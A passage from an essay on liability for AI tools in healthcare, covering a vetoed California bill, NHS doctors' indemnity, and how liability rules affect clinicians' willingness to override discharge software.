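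The vetoed California bill took a narrower approach. It would have stopped anyone who developed, modified or used an AI tool from defending themselves by arguing that a health worker should have overridden it. A failure to override could not have counted as a "superseding cause", the legal term for a later event that breaks the link between a wrong and its harm. The health worker could still have been liable for her own carelessness, but the company could not have used her failure to escape its share.

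Moving liability away from the clinician weakens her argument for control, because she can no longer say that she alone will pay for a mistake. It may weaken her wish for control less. NHS hospital doctors don't usually pay damages themselves, because the health service covers negligence claims from their NHS work. The diabetes specialist in Shared CAIRE worried about losing a licence, and a change in product liability would not affect the regulator's powers. Some doctors will also feel morally accountable to the patient regardless of who pays.

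A badly designed change could even discourage useful overrides. Suppose the developer is liable for errors when a doctor follows the system, but the doctor alone is liable when she overrides it. If she is 70 percent sure that an override would be right, overriding leaves a 30 percent chance that she will be wrong and liable, while following the system leaves a 70 percent chance that the patient will receive the wrong treatment at no legal risk to her. A fair rule would have to protect reasonable overrides as well as reasonable reliance, as the vetoed bill tried to do for workers facing retaliation.

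None of these changes affects the knowledge-based reason for clinician control. If the hospital were liable for everything its discharge software did, the doctor would still know that the 79-year-old woman had no antibiotics at home, and she would still be in danger without them. The hospital would also have a stronger interest in learning what the doctor knew.

A hospital that paid for both the software's errors and doctors' mistaken overrides would have a financial reason to find out which cost more. It might keep requiring doctors' approval for complicated discharges and drop it for routine ones. But a hospital guided only by liability would count mainly the errors that lead to claims. Patients seldom sue over an unnecessary weekend on a ward, so the hospital would tolerate too many overrides that delay discharge.
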